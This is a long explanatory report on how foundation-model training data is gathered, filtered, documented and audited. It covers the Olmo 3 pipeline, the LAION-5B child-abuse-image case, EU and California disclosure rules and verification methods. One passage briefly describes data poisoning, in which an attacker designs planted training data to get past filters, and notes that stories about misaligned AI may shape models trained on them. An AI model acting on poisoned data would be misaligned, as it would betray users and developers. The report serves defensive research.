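# Data provenance, curation and synthetic data in training safe foundation models

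## How training data is gathered, cleaned and used

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a broad body of data and then adapts to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on foundation models. A language model gets its knowledge and much of its behaviour from its training text, most of which is web pages that nobody on the development team has read. Data provenance is the record of where a piece of training data came from, under what terms, and what the developer did to it before training. Curation is deciding what enters the training set by selecting, filtering, deduplicating, rewriting and weighting data.

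Few developers publish enough for an outsider to trace their data from collection to training. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 language models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of documents at nearly every step. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer open model with much the same sequence of stages, so Olmo 3 is a fair guide to current practice.

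### From a web page to training text

Suppose a pharmacist publishes a web page explaining why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, downloads the page. The Olmo team took its web pages from 104 snapshots of the web published by a foundation called Common Crawl. The snapshots ran to the end of 2024 and held 252.6 billion documents. The pharmacist's page could easily appear among them dozens of times.

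The crawler saves pages as HTML, and text extraction separates the prose from the menus and scripts. Reflection, the company behind the large 2026 model Beam, wrote its own extraction program because open-source ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Developers then apply heuristic filters, which are simple fixed rules. The Olmo team dropped pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion.

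Deduplication then removes copies. Keeping one document per hash (a short fingerprint of the text) removed exact copies and cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. Near-copies are identified by their Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of short overlapping word sequences in two documents, their Jaccard similarity is |A∩B| / |A∪B|, the share of all the sequences that both documents contain. Computing this for every pair would take about 8 × 10^19 comparisons. The usual shortcut, MinHash, applies a random hash function to every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two documents get the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so a handful of such values per document, each from a different hash function, is enough to find the likely matches, and only those need a full comparison. After this step and another that cut repeated passages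 of 500 bytes or more, 9.7 billion documents remained.

For the quality filter, the team trained a small, fast classifier to distinguish good examples of text from bad ones. The good examples were collections of instructions and answers, chat logs, and plain-language explanations from a question forum. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text. "Quality" therefore means resemblance to a helpful answer, which is a sensible goal for an assistant but has no particular connection with truth or safety.

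Safety filtering is the least thorough part of the pipeline. For web text, the steps that Ettinger and colleagues list include the blocklist but nothing aimed at dangerous knowledge. They filtered more carefully for personal information in their collection of academic PDFs, where a language model sorted documents by type and the team removed the types that people do not normally publish, such as bank statements. This removed 4.9% of the pool. Most pretraining relies on simple rules that catch a small amount of harmful content, such as explicit profanity, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026). Some leading developers have announced that they do more, but *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for dangerous knowledge, found that none of these announcements gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much of it, or how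 well the filter had worked.

The surviving documents are mixed with other sources. To choose the proportions, the Olmo team trained many tiny models, each on a different mix, scored them on benchmark tasks, and fitted a regression to predict the scores of untested mixes. The objective contained no safety term. The chosen mix leans heavily towards science and software. Within each topic, the team repeated the best pages and dropped the worst; in one example, it discards the bottom 40% and uses the top 5% seven times. The final mix included 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those crawled, which supplied 76% of the training text. Academic PDFs made up another 14% and computer code 7%. The rest was mathematical web pages, research papers and a small amount of Wikipedia.

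During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to reduce the loss. Whatever the model learns from the pharmacist's page is spread over billions of parameters and mixed with everything else it learns.

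### Counting a filter's mistakes

Every filter in this pipeline throws away some good documents and lets some bad ones through. Three measures describe how often:

- Recall is the share of bad documents the filter catches.
- Precision is the share of removed documents that were bad.
- The false positive rate is the share of good documents it removes.

Reflection reported 92.0% recall, 89.5% precision and a 0.06% false positive rate for a filter that detects garbled, endlessly repeating text in scanned PDF pages. These numbers come from a real pipeline and look excellent, though the filter doesn't screen for safety.

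Precision would be much lower if bad documents were rarer. If r is recall, f is the false positive rate and p is the share of documents that are bad, precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). Suppose that one in 100,000 of Olmo's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents, or 97,000, contains something dangerous. A filter with Reflection's recall and false positive rate would catch about 89,000 of them and miss nearly 8,000. It would also remove 5.8 million harmless documents, so its precision would fall to about 1.5%. The pharmacist's page, which mentions toxic gases and household ingredients, is the kind of harmless document it would remove.

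Heuristic filters can remove good documents in bulk. Reflection ran a standard set of these filters over the technical web text it had selected for Beam and found that they would have removed between 80% and 88% of it, around 1.8 trillion tokens. If Reflection is right that this text was worth having, the filters have a very high false positive rate on technical writing, even if they work well on the web as a whole.

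There is no settled way to judge quality either. Reflection tested two widely used open-source quality classifiers on a small set of tricky documents that its staff had picked by hand. It measured the probability that a classifier ranks a random good document above a random bad one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The two scored 0.65 and 0.52, while Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91. Reflection designed the test, so the comparison favors its own classifier. But it also trained models on the web text that each classifier preferred, and its classifier again beat the open-source one it used as a baseline.

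### Tokens and the stages of training

Language models process text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Olmo's cleaned web pool held 36.5 trillion bytes of text, or about 8.1 trillion tokens, which is about four and a half characters per token. A 600-word page is roughly 800 tokens.

Developers first pretrain the model on the broad mix described above. Mid-training (also called annealing) continues on a much smaller, higher-quality mix with a large share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Developers often also train the model on long documents so that it can handle long inputs. Post-training then uses examples and rewards to shape the model's behaviour. The table compares three recent models: the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Beam, and Solar Open 2 (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

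| Stage | Olmo 3 32B | Solar Open 2 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | 10 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Mid-training | 100 billion per run | 1 trillion | 850 billion |
| Long documents | 100 billion | 900 billion | 100 billion |

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, it used about 2.25 million prompts with answers to imitate, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and roughly 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Fewer than 90,000 of the answers to imitate, under 4%, fall into the Olmo team's safety category.

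### Real data, synthetic data and distillation

Real data comes from people or the world, while synthetic data is training data that a model generated or rewrote. Olmo's pretraining mix is mostly real, but about 58% of its mid-training mix comes from sources that the team labels synthetic.

Some text is hard to classify as real or synthetic. One Olmo source, CraneMath, consists of mathematical web pages that people wrote and Qwen3, a model from another developer, rephrased. Although the ideas are human, the source counts as synthetic under the definition, which seems right because any error or tendency of the rewriting model can get into the text. Crawlers also gather model output that people have published online with nothing to mark it as AI-written. Olmo's snapshots run two years past the release of ChatGPT, so the "real" part of the mix must contain some of this text, and none of the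 steps above separates it out.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher. Much of Olmo's post-training uses distillation. The prompts came from a range of existing collections, and two stronger reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers. Unlike a rewritten web page, a distilled answer has no human source to consult, because the teacher generated it.

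### Three routes from data to harm

Training data can make a model unsafe because it teaches dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour, or because somebody planted it. It helps to distinguish these causes, because a filter built for one may do nothing about the others.

Dangerous knowledge usually appears in accurate, well-written documents published in good faith. A quality filter is likely to rate a paper on how to culture a pathogen highly, for example, so a safety filter has to find such text by subject. This raises the problem of dual use, because the same paper can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

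Training text can make a model behave badly even if it contains no secret information. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) treats filtering against misalignment separately from filtering out dangerous capabilities. Its examples include stories about misaligned AI systems, which may be self-fulfilling when a model trains on them, and descriptions of the traps that researchers set to test models. The harmful documents are much harder to identify in advance for misalignment than for dangerous capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, cites evidence that harmful data in pretraining sometimes worsens a system's safety and sometimes improves it.

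In data poisoning, an attacker plants data in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. The attacker can design the data to get past filters.

Some unsafe behaviour comes from none of these routes. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on sets with varying shares of unsafe pictures, and the models produced unsafe images even when that share was zero. When the training pictures were real rather than synthetic, the unsafe rate at zero was 23.1%. The paper attributes this to the model combining individually safe elements into an unsafe whole. The experiment did not test text, but if the same holds there, even a perfect filter on training data would not prevent all unsafe output.

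### Why a fault from pretraining is costly to undo

If a developer finds out after training that a few thousand documents taught the model something it should not know, there is no single entry to delete. The clean fix is to train again without those documents, and for Olmo 3 the base model took over 90% of all the computation. The 32B run lasted about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million, and 47 of those days came before post-training began. Olmo is a small model by current standards. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 newer processors for almost four weeks. Its main reinforcement-learning run was even larger, using 10,500 processors for four weeks, so pretraining no longer dominates every budget. Larger post-training runs increase the computation needed to fix an early fault, because a new base model has to go through post-training again.

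Reflection sets the whole sequence of training text before a run starts, so correcting a fault midway can change only the text the model has not yet read.

The cheap alternative is to leave the knowledge in place and train the model to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, warns that safety acquired this way can be fragile. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. For these models, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda, calls careful curation and filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, though this is expert judgement and not a measurement. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* gives another reason to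 leave dual-use material out, arguing that a developer can teach it later at reasonable cost, while an attacker would still find this quite expensive.

Later training can weaken the effect of filtering. *No Safe Dose* found that further training on only safe pictures raised the rate of unsafe output for every model tested, including those with the cleanest pretraining data.

### What "sustainable" means

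In this report, a way of supplying training data is sustainable if the supply of usable data lasts, the data's quality does not decline from one model generation to the next, and its origins can still be checked. A developer can meet any one of these conditions while failing the others.

A fully documented dataset can still run out, and the source of Olmo's mathematical web pages nearly has. The pages come from FineMath, a public dataset with a known cutoff date and selection rule, which anyone can download and inspect. It has 34.1 billion tokens at the quality the team wanted, but the training mix called for 152 billion, so the team repeated them about four and a half times. The team tried not to repeat any source more than about four to seven times, because the returns from repetition shrink fast. The shortage is not limited to mathematics, since only 13.7 trillion of Beam's 23.8 trillion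 training tokens are distinct.

Generating more text relieves the shortage but makes the other two requirements harder to meet. For another source, the Olmo team had a model write 100 new problems for each of 7,500 existing mathematics problems. The new set is a hundred times larger, but everything in it derives from the same 7,500 problems. Repeating this process over generations risks model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output degrade. Origins also become harder to trace. A CraneMath document derives from a web page and Qwen3, and Qwen3's developer has not disclosed what the model was trained on.

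Being able to check where data came from does not guarantee that there is enough of it or that it is good, and such checks are rarely possible. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the documentation of 41 language model releases. Of the 27 that published weights without the full training pipeline, 23 gave the size of the training data and five explained how the developer had acquired it. None met the paper's standard for describing which subject areas the data covered. The developers may well keep better records privately, but outsiders cannot check them.

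## Data provenance: what a record of origin contains

A trained model holds no list of the documents it learned from, so a developer who wants such a list has to keep one from the start. For the pharmacist's page about bleach and ammonia, a full provenance record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The page's web address |
| Date | When she wrote it, and when the crawler saved it |
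| Creator | The pharmacist |
| Licence | The terms on which she lets others reuse the text, if she gave any |
| Consent | Whether she agreed to AI training |
| Collection method | A Common Crawl snapshot |
| Transformations | Text extraction, filtering, removal of repeated passages, any rewriting by a model |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the exact text the model read |

Even this simple record can be wrong. If other sites copied the page, deduplication keeps only one version, which may have the address of a copying site and a later date than the original.

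*SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that keeps provenance records for scientific datasets. The tool records every data file, every processing step with its inputs and outputs, and every person or system responsible. A reader can trace a finished file back through these steps to the raw data.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, want a record to include additional fields, such as whether the data contains private information or graphic content. These fields are useful, but someone has to inspect the data to fill them in.

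### Content hashes

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Anyone who has the hash can check later whether a file is the one the developer used. A web address isn't enough for this check, because the owner can edit or delete the page after the crawler visits. Cleaning also alters the text, so a careful developer hashes both the raw page and the cleaned text.

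An exact hash can't identify near-copies, because cropping a photograph by even one pixel changes its hash. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, give similar images similar values. They can find altered copies, but they occasionally produce false matches.

### Licence, consent, authenticity and attribution

A licence is a document in which the owner of a work sets out how others may use it. It is an imperfect guide to consent, which is the creator's actual agreement to a use. Permission can also depend on somebody else. For example, a person may upload a video to YouTube under a permissive licence, but YouTube's terms of service still forbid outsiders to crawl it.

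Content is authentic if it comes from its apparent source and nobody has tampered with it, though authentic content can still be illegal. C2PA, a specification from Adobe, Microsoft and dozens of other companies, embeds cryptographic evidence of authenticity in a file. It works better for single photographs or recordings than for a dataset compiled from millions of them.

Attribution here means working out which training data caused a particular output. (In licences, it means giving credit.) If a chatbot gives bad advice about bleach, a provenance record lets the developer list every training document that mentions bleach. Finding out which of those documents led to the advice is a separate and much harder problem.

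### How accurate are existing records?

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and legal experts, checked by hand the records of 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections, all of the kind developers use in post-training (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *The Data Provenance Initiative*). For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had attached to the data itself, which often meant following links through papers and code repositories.

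GitHub listed no licence for 72% of the datasets, Hugging Face for 69% and Papers with Code for 70%. The annotators reduced the share with no identified licence to about 31%. On Hugging Face, 894 of the 1,289 datasets with a blank licence field did have a licence.

Some of the licences that the sites did list were wrong. The paper's headline figure, that Hugging Face labelled 27% of datasets too permissively, includes restricted datasets whose label was blank. A developer choosing data for a commercial product would care more about restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use, and the annotators classed 122 of those (26%) as restricted to non-commercial or academic use. The equivalent figures are 11% for GitHub and 2% for Papers with Code. A common cause was that contributors mistook a project's code licence for its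 data licence. Some of these errors are debatable, because the team treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, and it's unclear whether those terms bind people who never agreed to them.

Much of the record disappears when people repackage data. The Flan Collection, for example, bundles 450 datasets. People who assemble such collections usually cite the papers for the individual datasets but don't compile a list of the original sources, and people who reuse a collection may cite only the collection. To recover the sources, volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand. For 7% of the datasets, they could identify the source only as "undisclosed web".

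The group's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covers 3,916 text, speech and video datasets. The group also checked the terms of the original sources, meaning the websites that supplied the material or the AI models that generated it. The percentages below are shares of tokens for text and of hours for speech and video.

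| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets traced | 3,717 | 95 | 104 |
| Dataset licence restricts commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source restricts it | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Licence and source terms conflict | 79% | 55% | 65% |

For text, the restriction often comes from companies that forbid customers from using their models' output to build competing models. For speech and video, it comes mostly from the terms of websites and social media platforms, especially YouTube, which supplies 69% of the speech and 71% of the video.

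The 99.8% again describes text datasets for post-training, not the web pages in a pretraining mix. A dataset falls in that row if even one of its sources is restricted, and whether anyone can enforce such terms is an open legal question. The conflicts are better evidence of how much information goes missing, because a developer who reads only the dataset's licence wouldn't learn of the restriction.

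Records of synthetic data have gaps too. The most commonly listed generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", which accounted for 15% of the synthetic datasets. That entry is too vague for the creator field, because OpenAI has used the name for several different models.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces licences from datasets to models to the applications built with them, examining the files at each stage. The record can be lost at each handover, so an audit that stops at the model would miss any loss between the model and the application.

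### The missing infrastructure

Many tools exist for recording provenance. In a 2024 position paper, Longpre and colleagues review content authenticity techniques, ways for creators to opt out of training, documentation standards, and libraries that collect information about datasets. They argue that each tool solves part of the problem in isolation and that no complete system exists.

The libraries show a trade-off between coverage, detail and accuracy. Common Crawl is accurate and covers much of the web, but it gives little more than a web address, a crawl time and the raw document. Hugging Face covers a huge number of datasets, but its documentation is uneven and often incorrect. The Data Provenance Initiative's library is detailed and accurate, but it covers far less because it needs expert labour.

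The paper calls for a common framework that works for any type of data, lets people verify the entries, can accommodate new fields, and is structured so that software can combine records. If a developer merges 300 datasets, a program should be able to work out the licence terms of the result and trace every part to its source, whereas with free-text documentation a person would have to read 300 documents.

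A good format would not be enough, though. Longpre and colleagues point out that a company that discloses its data is more likely to be sued, and they suggest legal protection for those that do. This legal risk seems a more serious obstacle than the format. Adding a hash is easy with software, but companies still need a reason to publish evidence against themselves, which is partly why some governments have turned to disclosure laws.

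### Does better provenance make models safer?

Most of the evidence so far concerns licences, and a licence has no obvious connection with danger. A paper on how to culture a pathogen can have a perfectly documented, fully permissive one. The case for provenance as a safety measure needs three further claims:

1. Developers can find out where their data came from.
2. Where data came from predicts how hazardous it is.
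3. Developers who learn of a hazard act on it.

Longpre and colleagues make a weaker claim. They describe provenance as a prerequisite for assessing risks, but say that a standard "cannot directly address most AI harms" and warn that a poor one could create a false sense of security.

The audits partly support the first claim. Experts found a licence for about 69% of the text datasets, and some of the rest may never have had one. But these were named datasets, usually described in a paper. A crawled web page has an address but often no reliable author or date of writing. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a model might help infer missing provenance, but advises caution because models can hallucinate. It's much easier to record the origin when collecting the data than later, so the claim is more plausible for future datasets than for existing ones.

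The origin of data predicts some hazards. The 2024 audit cites earlier research finding that user-generated web content is more likely than curated material to contain personal information, and that social media has known problems with toxicity and false claims. The best way to test whether origin also predicts rarer and more serious hazards is to use a dataset whose sources were public from the beginning.

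### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web. The non-profit LAION assembled it from Common Crawl, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Each entry included the image's web address, caption, information about the language, and a score for how likely the image was to be unsafe. LAION (2023) says that it also filtered for illegal content before release.

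In December 2023, Thiel (2023), a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel used perceptual and exact hashes to look for known images, and used classifiers and a search for neighbours of the matches to find new candidates. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the team examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, or about one in 5.8 million of the whole dataset. The researchers considered this a significant undercount. According to IT World Canada, the reasons included gaps in the industry's hash lists and the disappearance of some images from the web before the team looked.

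#### Origin was a weak predictor

The illegal images came from many sources, including "mainstream social media websites and popular adult video sites", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. Reddit, Twitter, Blogspot and WordPress were among the hosts. Blocking these sites would have removed a great many harmless images to exclude very few illegal ones.

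The unsafe score, which a classifier computed from the image itself, was more informative. LAION (2024) found that the overwhelming majority of the abuse images it later identified scored above 0.99 out of 1. Filtering on the score was still imprecise. For the cleaned dataset, LAION removed entries that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious keywords in their text. This removed 65 million entries, or about 29,000 for every suspected abuse image it had identified. The rule would also have missed 92 samples that Thiel supplied, because they scored below the threshold.

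#### Developers were slow to act

Fortune (2023) reports that Thiel's investigation began in September 2023 with a tip from another researcher, who had seen worrying keywords in the image descriptions. Developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). 404 Media found messages on LAION's public Discord server showing that its leaders already knew such material might be in their datasets. LAION had warned users that the dataset was "uncurated" and might contain harmful content even in its safe subset.

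LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day it learned of the Stanford report. It complained that it had heard about the report from the press a day before publication, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. If they had told LAION first, it might have taken the links down sooner. But the forum posts and Discord messages suggest that LAION would not have withdrawn the dataset without a published count and press attention.

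#### The record made the clean-up possible

Thiel could investigate because the dataset was open. Anyone could read the captions and follow the addresses, which outsiders can't do with a company's private collection. The Stanford team scanned only LAION's data for the report, so the report doesn't show that this data was worse than other datasets.

However, the addresses had a serious limitation, because the image at a web address can change. A set of image hashes made a systematic clean-up possible. LAION had computed them in early 2023, after the original release, for an unrelated reason: researchers had shown that an attacker could take over an old address and put a different image there.

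In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave LAION about 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links. LAION compared these and Thiel's list with the hashes of its dataset and found 2,236 suspect links, without anyone there having to open a link or look at an image. According to LAION's log, only one match came from the hash of a web address. The others came from image hashes, a field that the original release lacked.

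Exact matching has limits too. The two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links. Only Thiel found the other 1,089 or more. His methods could also find altered copies and uncatalogued images, though some of these candidates may have been false alarms. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. That bound is reasonable for images on the lists, but it can't rule out abuse images that nobody had identified.

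LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Many people still had copies of the original, and publishing a list of the illegal links would have helped abusers find the material. LAION's solution was for them to compare their copy with the new version and delete any entries the new version lacked. LAION had also removed tens of millions of other entries, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal.

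No comparable fix existed for models already trained on the images. Thiel's report recommended that developers retire such models and stop distributing them where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) noted that the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face more than eight months after Thiel's report came out.

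## Checking a developer's claims about its training data

Outsiders can rarely inspect a training set the way Thiel inspected LAION-5B, so they have to rely on what the developer discloses or test the model. The methods differ in how much cooperation they need from the developer and in what they can establish.

| Method | What the developer has to provide | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | A short description of the data | What the developer claims to have used |
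| Audit trail | Internal records | What staff recorded at the time, and who approved it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A cryptographic proof of the training run | That the run used one fixed set of data |
| Test on the finished model | The model's output, sometimes more | That the model probably learned from certain data or from a certain teacher |

### Disclosure laws

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, and open-source models get no exemption. A provider has to disclose:

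- roughly how much text, image or other data it used, by choosing one of three very broad ranges
- the large public datasets it used
- which crawlers it ran, when, and the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content (small companies can list fewer)
- some basic information about its use of customers' data
- the names of any models on the market that generated synthetic data for it
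- what it did about copyright and illegal content

Providers don't have to reveal the proportions of their training data mix, and they can describe licensed and private data in general terms. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

The pharmacist probably couldn't learn from the summary whether a model had trained on her page, because a small site is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains by volume. The Commission recommends that providers answer such questions on request, but they can refuse. A list of domains is also a poor guide to hazards, since LAION-5B included illegal images hosted on mainstream sites.

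New models have needed a summary since 2 August 2025, and older ones have until 2 August 2027, according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open data portal. The EU's AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, it will only check whether the provider filled in the template correctly, not whether particular works were in the training data.

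*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four published summaries in January 2026, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. It found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The AI Office's enforcement powers were due to start only on 2 August 2026, so some of these companies may have published summaries since.

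The researchers scored each document on up to 242 questions, giving more weight to the important ones. "Transparency" measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and "usefulness" measures whether people can find and understand it.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
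| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A high score mostly means that the provider filled in the form well. Bria AI got full marks for transparency in all six sections about data, but it reported using only licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. At the other extreme, when asked whether it had used public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

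The rules leave another gap for modified models. A company that modifies an existing model has to name the original but only has to describe the data it added. Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral, so a reader of Bielik's summary couldn't find out what data the original model was trained on.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets, covering twelve topics, according to the legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (Chambers, 2026). The topics include the sources of the data, the collection period, any cleaning, and the use of synthetic data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, points out that the law doesn't expressly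 require a searchable list of works. The law also has no enforcement clause, so the state would have to enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law, according to *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker. OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries.

xAI sued California's attorney general in late 2025 on First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendment grounds, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from an association of privacy professionals. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement while the case continues. As Jones Walker stresses, the judge found only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't rule that the law is constitutional. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports. Free-speech advocates don't all side with xAI. The Knight Institute's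 *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief in the appeal, which argues that the public needs more transparency about these systems.

### Audit trails

A summary describes the data once, usually after training. An audit trail is a running log of what happened and who decided it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose one that covers a model's whole life. For pretraining, it would include:

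- the origin and licence of each part of the training set
- the rules for deduplication and filtering
- the exact version of the dataset that entered training
- the training settings and the evaluations that justified release
- who approved the run, and any exceptions they made for particular sources

The log would link each fine-tuning run to a version of the dataset and to the people who approved its use. If the developer used human feedback, the log would also record where the feedback came from and which reward models the developer trained on it.

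The approvals are the main addition to ordinary engineering records. Suppose an investigator finds that a model learned something dangerous from a collection of scientific papers. Experiment-tracking software might show that the collection was in the training data, but the investigator would also want to know whether someone waived the safety filter for it and why. Ojewale and colleagues argue that such decisions are often recorded only in emails and scattered documents.

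The log also has to be tamper-evident. Commonly, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks its link to the entries after it. If an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash, the company can't change earlier entries without the outsider being able to detect it. The company could still have written a false entry originally or left a dataset out.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

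A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Here the statement is that a developer started from a particular public model, trained it on a particular set of data under stated rules, and got exactly the weights it released. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that works as follows:

1. The developer commits to the data. It hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash is left. The result is called a Merkle tree, and its final hash, the root, changes if any record changes. The commitment also covers each record's source, licence and preprocessing, and any quotas, such as a limit on how much data can come from one source.
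2. A verifiable sampler selects the records for each training step. The developer therefore can't claim to have sampled the whole dataset while really training on a favoured part of it. The selection can stay hidden from the verifier.
3. The developer proves that it calculated each update to the weights correctly. The proof system handles ordinary neural network arithmetic badly, so the developer uses fixed-point numbers and replaces some functions with lookup tables.
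4. The system combines the proofs for all the steps into a single short proof.
5. The developer ties this proof to the provenance records and the released model. Secure hardware can add evidence about which code ran.

The system reduces computation by using LoRA for fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the developer has to train and prove updates to only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

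Even so, each training step took between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds to prove, at ranks of 8 and 16 and a length of 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 47 to 87 hours, but checking the final proof, which is about 4 to 6 megabytes, takes less than 0.2 seconds. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 2–3%. These are the developers' own figures.

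The demonstration covers only LoRA fine-tuning, a much smaller job than pretraining. As a crude comparison, Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens would make about 2.7 billion sequences of 2,048 tokens. If each took 16.8 seconds to prove, one prover would need about 1,400 years. Many machines could share the work, but pretraining also updates every weight in the model, so each step would take more computation.

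The proof also doesn't verify its inputs. It can show that a developer trained only on records labelled with a permissive licence, but not that the labels are right, and existing labels are often wrong. The proof starts from an existing public model, so it doesn't cover anything that model had already learned.

### Membership inference

An outsider can try to avoid depending on the developer's cooperation by testing the finished model. Membership inference asks whether a specific record was in the training set. The usual idea is that a model assigns a higher probability to text it has seen. Some text is easy to predict anyway, so a common version of the test subtracts the loss of a reference model:

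score = loss under the suspect model − loss under the reference model

A low score suggests that the suspect model trained on the text.

This works badly for large pretraining sets. The pharmacist's page is about 800 tokens, or one part in seven billion of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the model may have read it only once. Thousands of other pages also warn against mixing bleach with ammonia, so a low score could mean that the model read her page, a near-copy of it, or a lot of similar advice. To find out how often the test gives a false alarm, she would need a version of the same model trained without her page, which she can't get. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites earlier research which argues that membership inference can't reliably show whether a specific record was used, especially for large models.

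A developer can easily evade the test, even when the fine-tuning set is small. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagined a company that fine-tunes a model on 7,000 private patient-doctor conversations, then claims that it used only synthetic conversations from ChatGPT. They built such a model from Qwen3-4B and simulated several ways the company could hide what it had done.

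In one case, the company paraphrased the private conversations before training. The private data averaged a score of 0.411, while the ChatGPT data, which the model hadn't trained on, averaged 0.115. The lower score wrongly pointed to the ChatGPT data. In another case, the company trained a teacher on the private data and distilled it into the released model using the ChatGPT conversations. The private data scored 0.198 and the ChatGPT data −0.020, which again supported the company's false claim. Huang and colleagues think this happened because synthetic conversations are simpler and easier to predict. The second case is arguably less clear-cut because the released model did train on the ChatGPT data, but a result that appeared to clear the company would still be misleading.

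### Fingerprints of a dataset

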